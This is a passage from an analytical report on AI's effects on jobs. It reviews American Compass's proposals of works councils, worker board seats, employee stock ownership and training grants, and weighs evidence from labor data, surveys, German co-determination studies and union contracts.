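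The payroll data don't necessarily contradict EIG's finding that exposure made no difference to young people's unemployment. A graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer may work in a shop or go back to school, and so never count as an unemployed programmer. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and finds some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers. It also relays accounts from human resource executives that firms are merging roles and avoiding new hires where AI can do many of the tasks. Counts of AI layoffs would miss jobs that employers decide not to advertise.

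Cass's figures for software employment have the same limitation. In 2025, he wrote, employment in software publishing and computer system design was less than 2% below its 2022 peak and 15% above its level five years earlier. Eckhardt and Goldschlag similarly found that employment in publishing, the part of the information sector with the highest AI use, had leveled off above its pre-pandemic level but below its earlier trend. Total employment can hold up for years while firms keep experienced staff and hire few beginners, which hurts people trying to enter the industry.

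His last piece of evidence is the most dated. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks in projects the developers knew well. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. The trial was well designed for its question, and it is still a good reason to be cautious about trusting people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

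Cass's claim that AI "tended to reduce productivity" among programmers was a fair summary of one experiment when he made it, but is a poor guide to programming in late 2026. The experiment covered a small group of experts using the tools of early 2025, and coding tools have improved greatly since. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that even robust conclusions about one generation of AI models could quickly become obsolete.

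### How many jobs are secure

American Compass calls a job "secure" if it pays more than $40,000 a year, comes with health insurance and paid time off, and has predictable hours and earnings. By this definition, 40% of American jobs were secure in 2023, and 30% of workers without a college degree had secure jobs. The pay threshold is fairly modest, at about $19 an hour for full-time work.

The measure captures what wage statistics leave out. A job paying $60,000 with no health insurance fails, and so does a part-time job with a high hourly wage that pays only $35,000 a year. But it also combines problems that have different remedies. A minimum wage does nothing about erratic schedules, and the headline figure doesn't show how many jobs fail on pay alone.

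Cass writes that the low share of secure jobs is a sign of a labor market where technological disruption never took hold. A figure for a single year can't establish that causal link, because it doesn't show whether secure jobs were more common in 1995 or whether they are more common in industries that automated. Weak unions, import competition and high insurance costs could all produce the same 40%.

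Cass has better evidence for the connection between pay and productivity. He quotes Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, who reports that industries with more educated workers in 1989 had stronger productivity growth through 2017. Winship also reports that when a firm's productivity rises, all its employees get raises, though the best paid get the largest. Men lost out partly because they moved from manufacturing into services, where productivity is lower and grows more slowly. These findings support the view that too little technology has held back pay in many jobs. They also suggest that faster productivity growth could widen inequality within firms, which Cass would need worker power to prevent.

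### What Americans expect from AI

The fear of worse jobs that American Compass reports from its 2026 survey is hard to check against other polls, which find plenty of worry but often ask about the number of jobs and not their quality. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reports that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The increase was smaller in older groups, such as people aged 65 and over, among whom the figure rose from 58% to 63%. The poll doesn't directly confirm American Compass's result, because someone could expect fewer jobs but also expect the remaining ones to improve.

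A survey by Ipsos for the liberal Groundwork Collaborative addresses the subject more directly. According to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026), it covered 1,533 people aged 18 to 75 who were employed or loosely attached to the workforce. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers. The other answer offered was that AI would make work better by taking over repetitive tasks and helping with harder ones. Neither answer fits well for a worker who expects layoffs but easier work for those who stay.

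In Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 51% of workers say that the gains from AI will go only or mostly to owners and executives, and 6% say that most or all will go to workers. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October poll of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs, a view close to Ricardo's 1821 view of machinery.

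Exact percentages depend heavily on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found that 52% think AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The direction of opinion is much more reliable than any single number, since all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

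These surveys don't establish what AI is doing to employment, because respondents may be reporting their own experience or repeating what they have read. In an EIG paper on the Stanford finding, Iscenko and Millet (2026) describe how headlines and business reports amplify graduates' belief that AI is removing entry-level jobs. Surveys are better evidence of which policies people might accept and whom they distrust. American Compass can reasonably cite them to show that promises of general prosperity won't reassure workers who expect their employers to keep the gains.

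Opinion surveys give less support to Cass's expectation that blue-collar workers will benefit more from AI than high-end knowledge workers. In the Groundwork Collaborative survey, 46% of workers with a college degree thought AI would improve their own jobs, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. The less educated workers may be wrong, and many have little experience with AI, since only 21% of blue-collar workers use it at work at least monthly. But American Compass most needs to persuade these workers that faster automation is in their interest.

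## Studies of worker voice, ownership and training behind the proposals

Workers have more reason to accept automation if they get a say in how employers use it or a share of the gains. American Compass proposes works councils, seats for workers on company boards and a grant for on-the-job training. Among the outside contributors to its 2025 collection, Manley also favors wage boards, which bring together workers, employers and the state to set pay and standards across an industry, and Moriarty wants workers to own shares in the companies that employ them.

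### Works councils and the ban on company unions

In the 1930s, employers often used "company unions" that claimed to represent workers while keeping real unions out. Congress banned them through Section 8(a)(2) of the NLRA. In a 2021 proposal for American Compass, Griswold argues that the ban also outlaws useful cooperation. His example is Volkswagen's plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where the company wanted a German-style works council in 2014. Volkswagen supported an organizing drive by the United Auto Workers because a council would have been illegal without a union. The workers voted against the union, so the plant got neither a union nor a council.

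Under present law, a nonunion insurer with 4,000 employees and $2 billion in revenue could install an AI tool to draft claims decisions without consulting anyone. Managers could survey the staff, but they would risk violating Section 8(a)(2) if they set up and paid for an elected committee to discuss how the tool would change workloads and schedules. The claims handlers could vote for a union and bargain, but newly unionized workers wait an average of 465 days for a first contract, according to a Bloomberg Law figure in NPR's *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans* (2026), and by then the tool would probably be in daily use.

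Under Griswold's proposal, the claims handlers could form a council without a union. A majority would have to approve it in a fair election, and workers alone would choose their representatives. The council could report the tool's mistakes or ask for time to learn it, but it could not bargain over pay, and nothing in the proposal would let it veto the tool. Congress would list the subjects councils may discuss, so the council could discuss the tool only if the list included technology.

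American Compass' *Workers in the Boardroom* (2023), a policy brief, reassures companies that the rules on board seats would apply only where the corporation consents to form a worker-management organization. An employer that doesn't want to consult its workers could presumably refuse. The proposal would legalize cooperation where both sides want it, which is worthwhile, but it would give workers little leverage over the employers they have most reason to worry about.

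Marco Rubio and JD Vance, then senators, introduced a weaker version in January 2024. Their *Teamwork for Employees and Managers Act of 2024*, or TEAM Act, would let the insurer start the body with the consent of "any number of employees". Members could discuss pay but not bargain over it. Small employers could dissolve the body at any time. Once the body had existed for five years, a company as large as the insurer would need cause to dissolve it, but any reasonable business purpose would count, as judged by the company's own directors. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the NLRA, would have no authority over these bodies.

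The Senate referred the bill to a committee on its first day, and LegiScan (2024), which tracks legislation, records no action after that. The bill expired with that Congress, and Section 8(a)(2) is still law. A Republican Congress passed an earlier TEAM Act, from 1995, but President Clinton vetoed it at the urging of organized labor.

Many on the left still think such bodies would weaken unions. Chris Brady, a member of the Boston Democratic Socialists of America, objects that nonunion works councils give workers a new way to talk to management but no bargaining power. Brady (2026), in *Who Are The 'Pro-Worker' Republicans?*, describes American Compass as a way to contain the pressure workers are building. He compares it to Romney's health reform in Massachusetts, which he thinks took momentum from the campaign for universal healthcare by slightly improving the existing system.

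American Compass replies that employers can hardly dominate an organization that workers must vote for and can dissolve on their own. Griswold would also bar employers from using a council to defuse a union drive, enforce that ban with meaningful penalties, and reserve collective bargaining for unions. These safeguards address the fear of company unions fairly well, but they don't address Brady's point about bargaining power.

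The TEAM Act lacks most of them. It does make a large employer wait two years after workers vote against a union before setting up a body, "unless otherwise specified" in a certification that the employer itself makes. American Compass recommends the bill's 2022 version as further reading, so Brady has some reason to judge the group by the legislation as well as by Griswold's more careful proposal.

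### Board seats and the German evidence

Griswold would also let councils and unions elect one or two company directors, starting with the largest corporations. He says the main purpose is to exchange information and build trust. Before the insurer's board approves the tool, a worker director could ask what will happen to the claims handlers, but the other directors could outvote her.

German co-determination goes much further. In companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. In larger companies they elect half, though the chair, who is usually a shareholder representative, can break ties. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Tammy Baldwin have proposed giving workers between a third and 45% of board seats, which Griswold thinks goes too far.

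| | American Compass's proposal | TEAM Act of 2024 | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a workplace body | A majority of workers, if the employer consents | The employer, employees or both, by mutual consent | Workers, in workplaces with more than five employees |
| Its role in setting pay | None | Discussion only | Local negotiation where industry agreements allow it |
| Worker directors | One or two, at first in the largest corporations | One, without a vote, at firms with over $1 billion in revenue and over 3,000 employees | A third of the board, or half in companies with more than 2,000 employees |

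The best evidence on board seats comes from a change in German law. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) studied stock corporations, which until 1994 generally had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, whatever the company's size. A last-minute political compromise abolished the rule for smaller companies incorporated on or after August 10, 1994, but kept it for older ones, so two similar companies founded a few months apart could have permanently different boards. The economists compared companies founded up to two years before or after the cutoff. As a check, they also looked at limited liability companies founded in the same years, because the rules for those companies had not changed.

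Companies with worker directors paid an estimated 0.4% to 2.3% more, too small a difference to distinguish from no effect, and the main comparisons rule out a gain above 4%. Pay within these companies was no more equal, and workers' share of output did not rise. The companies with worker directors had more capital, although some economists had predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim part of the returns (the hold-up problem). Their value added per worker was also 2% to 8% higher.

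This weakens a common business objection to worker directors, but it also makes board seats a poor way to get workers a larger share of the gains from AI. The one or two seats Griswold proposes would usually be less than a third of an American board, so any effect would probably be smaller. Most of the German companies also had fewer than 500 employees, which makes them an imperfect guide to the giant corporations where he would start.

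American Compass's 2023 brief gives a much larger productivity gain, 16% to 21%. The figure comes from an earlier draft by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), which used a larger sample of firms and different data. The lower estimate had been public for more than two years when the brief appeared. Manley's 2025 essay for American Compass more accurately reports that board representation doesn't raise pay or output but does increase investment.

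Jäger and Schoefer later reviewed the wider evidence with Shakked Noy in *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, written for the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a labor-aligned think tank. They conclude that board seats and works councils have mostly zero or slightly positive effects. In most European countries, councils have only a right to information and consultation. German councils are stronger, since they can force an employer to defend a dismissal in a labor court. They may raise wages a little, but the evidence on strong councils is less reliable. American Compass's version would resemble the weaker kind.

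The few studies of worker representation and automation are mildly encouraging. European workplaces with employee representatives are more likely to adopt advanced technology, though this is only a correlation. When German manufacturers automated, their existing workers tended to move into more skilled and better-paid tasks, while young workers and new entrants did worse. That should worry American Compass, because the current employees who elect a council have little reason to protect people the firm hasn't hired yet. So far, AI seems most likely to have hurt young people looking for a first job.

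### Bargaining over new technology

German unions usually negotiate for a whole industry in a region, whereas American unions can at best bargain with one company at a time. Manley thinks this explains much of American unions' hostility to technology. A new tool typically affects every firm in an industry, so a company that promises its union retraining or a share of the savings may end up with higher costs than its nonunion competitors. Unionized companies therefore avoid bargaining over technology, and workers resist it because they can see which jobs will disappear but not which will replace them. When Manley was a young machine operator, his shop steward told him to "make the work last". He placated his colleagues by reminding them that "machines that make more can pay more".

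Unions have done better where their agreements cover an industry's leading companies. The United Auto Workers required automakers to retrain displaced workers, limit layoffs at certain plants and share profits. Hollywood writers limited studios' use of AI to write or rewrite scripts without human credit, and actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and be paid for them. But unions represent fewer than 6% of private-sector workers, and less than 2% in finance, insurance and software, where many jobs are highly exposed to AI.

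Sean O'Brien told Cass in an interview for American Compass that the Teamsters object to how companies implement technology, not to innovation itself. His model is the union's contract with UPS, which requires the company to meet with the union well before it introduces new technology. If they can't agree on creating full-time jobs, an arbitrator decides whether the company can or should have created them. O'Brien would accept retraining if workers keep the same benefits, earn more and get a job with a future. He expects AI to eliminate many accounting and middle-management jobs, and he wants the remaining workers to demand part of the savings.

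The last demand only helps people whose jobs are safe. O'Brien seems unsure that his members' jobs are, since he criticized Colorado's governor for vetoing a requirement that commercial vehicles have human operators. When the governor told him that driverless trucks were 10 or 12 years away, O'Brien asked where the drivers would go then.

At American Compass's 2026 summit, O'Brien debated Alex Karp, chief executive of the data analytics company Palantir. They have similar expectations for blue-collar work. Karp said in an interview that fears of AI replacing manufacturing and skilled workers were untrue and that "it's kind of the opposite" (Mathews, 2025, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says U.S. labor workers won’t lose their jobs*). In June 2026 he was more worried about the public's reaction to AI layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported that he called the situation "very, very explosive" and that Palantir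 plans to reduce its own headcount. Fear of a backlash may make executives more willing to talk to unions, but an arbitrator protects O'Brien's members better.

A union needs a contract before it can enforce terms like these. Just over a third of new bargaining units get one within a year, according to the labor law blog OnLabor (2026). The labor board cannot make either side accept particular terms. The Faster Labor Contracts Act, which the Teamsters support, would require employers to start bargaining within 10 days. A mediator could step in after 90 days, and after another 30 days without agreement, arbitrators would impose a contract. The insurer's claims handlers could then have binding rules on the AI tool within months of forming a union.

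The House passed the bill on June 9, 2026, by 230 votes to 193, with 20 Republicans in favor. Michigan Public's *House approves bill to speed up union contract negotiations* (2026) reports that Republican opponents called it government overreach. Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsors the bill in the Senate, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expected it to face difficulty there and possibly a presidential veto.

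EPI has also written about AI, and it agrees with American Compass that bargaining power matters more than technology. EPI points to the late 1990s, when the internet spread quickly and wages still grew for most workers because unemployment was very low. It also describes hiring software in the 2010s that rejected applicants who had been out of work for six months. Banning the software would have helped some of them get jobs, but other unemployed people would have missed out because there were too few jobs. EPI concludes that national policy should strengthen workers' bargaining position and leave rules about AI to individual workplaces.

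To do this, EPI wants stronger unions, a higher minimum wage and sustained low unemployment, while American Compass puts more faith in nonunion councils, tariffs and immigration limits. Their shared argument is weaker if AI becomes a good substitute for many kinds of workers, because workers who are easy to replace have little bargaining power. EPI acknowledges that AI could be the exception to the historical pattern EPI describes.

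### Employee ownership

Moriarty's essay for American Compass starts from the economist Richard Freeman's argument that the effect of robots on workers depends on who owns the robots. If a growing share of income goes to the owners of machines, workers need some income from capital. Moriarty prefers to provide it through the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), which Congress wrote into pension law in 1974.

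Suppose a founder sells her company to its workers for $20 million. The ESOP trust buys the shares with money borrowed from a bank and perhaps also from the founder. The company repays the loan from its cash flow. If it repays a tenth each year, a tenth of the shares also move into workers' accounts, usually divided according to salary and length of service. If the shares were divided by salary alone, someone who earns 1% of the payroll would receive $20,000 of shares a year at the original price. When workers leave or retire, the company buys their shares back. The tax code encourages such sales by letting the founder defer capital gains tax if she sells at least 30% of the company.

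Moriarty relies on *Are Employee-Owned Firms Luddites?* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2024), a study of American manufacturing plants. He reports that plants with broad employee ownership were more likely to adopt robots. A summary of the research, *Corporate governance, ownership, and the introduction of new technology*, explains that the study matched ESOP firms with conventional ones by size, industry, local labor market and whether their shares were publicly traded. It extends the finding to AI and reports that plants were more likely to adopt AI where workers had more money in the ESOP.

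Moriarty adds that both kinds of firm hired more people after adopting robots. *Robots and Work*, a companion study by Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), found that employment rose 15% at plants that adopted robots, relative to similar plants that didn't. But the plants without robots lost jobs, apparently because they lost business to automated competitors, so some of the 15% is work that moved between plants. Workers at the plants that lost business don't benefit from employee share ownership at the firms that gained it.

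Firms also choose whether to become employee-owned. A company needs steady cash flow to repay an ESOP loan, and steady cash flow also helps it buy robots. Matching firms by size and industry doesn't account for differences in cash flow or management quality. Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity*, address part of the problem by using Census data that include a large survey of management practices. They estimate that adopting an ESOP raises labor productivity by 5.6% to 6.7%. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of firms, but owners still decide when to sell to their workers and may do so when they expect the business to do well.

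The usual objection to ESOPs is that they tie a worker's savings to the company that also pays her wages. Moriarty answers that workers put in none of their own money, and that ESOP companies are more likely to offer a second, diversified retirement plan than other companies are to offer any plan. Xu, Blasi and colleagues found in *Employee Ownership, Employment, and Work-from-Home in the Covid-19 Shock* (2024) that firms with majority ESOP ownership kept a larger share of their jobs during the pandemic.

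These are good reasons to think that most workers with an ESOP are better off than with nothing, but an ESOP is poor insurance against AI. If a competitor uses AI to undercut the company, its workers can lose their jobs and much of the value of their shares at the same time. Freeman wanted workers to own the machines that compete with them, but an ESOP gives them shares in their own employer. A diversified fund would come closer to his idea, although it would give workers no special stake in making their own workplace more productive.

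ESOPs are already legal, and Moriarty counts about 6,000 privately held ESOP companies with some three million workers. In 2025 he hoped Congress would pass the American Ownership and Resilience Act, a bipartisan bill to create a federal investment facility that would help finance more ESOPs. So far, direct federal support is tiny. Congress appropriated $2 million for the Labor Department's Employee Ownership Initiative in fiscal year 2026, according to *Legislative Opportunities to Protect and Enhance ESOPs* (2026), a lobbying document.

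### Training grants

American Compass's proposed training grant resembles the American Workforce Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced with Vance as a cosponsor. Manley recommends the bill as a model. It would pay employers up to $9,000 for each worker they train on the job, plus $1,000 for each trainee they hire afterward. Trainees would need a high school diploma or equivalent but could not have a bachelor's degree. A 1% tax on the largest private university endowments would cover part of the cost. Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended in January 2025.

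The job must also pay at least 80% of the local median household income. Where that median is $75,000, the employer would have to pay $60,000, 50% more than the $40,000 threshold in American Compass's definition of a secure job. This would stop employers from collecting the grant for dead-end work, but it would also rule out many ordinary first jobs, partly because household income often includes two people's earnings.

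Manley cites a Labor Department apprenticeship program in which 99% of employers reported indirect benefits. Of these employers, 84% said the benefits were at least as significant as the apprentice's direct contribution to output. The figures suggest that employers liked the program, but they come from firms that had chosen to take part, and they don't show whether apprentices earned more than similar people who trained elsewhere. They also don't show how much training the firms would have paid for anyway, which matters when judging a subsidy of up to $9,000 a person.

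A training grant that requires a job at the end has an advantage over general retraining, because employers won't claim it to teach skills they don't need. But it would help least where AI has reduced hiring, because employers there have fewer jobs to offer. It would also exclude the college graduates who are struggling to find entry-level work in software and other occupations exposed to AI, unless Congress changed the eligibility rules.
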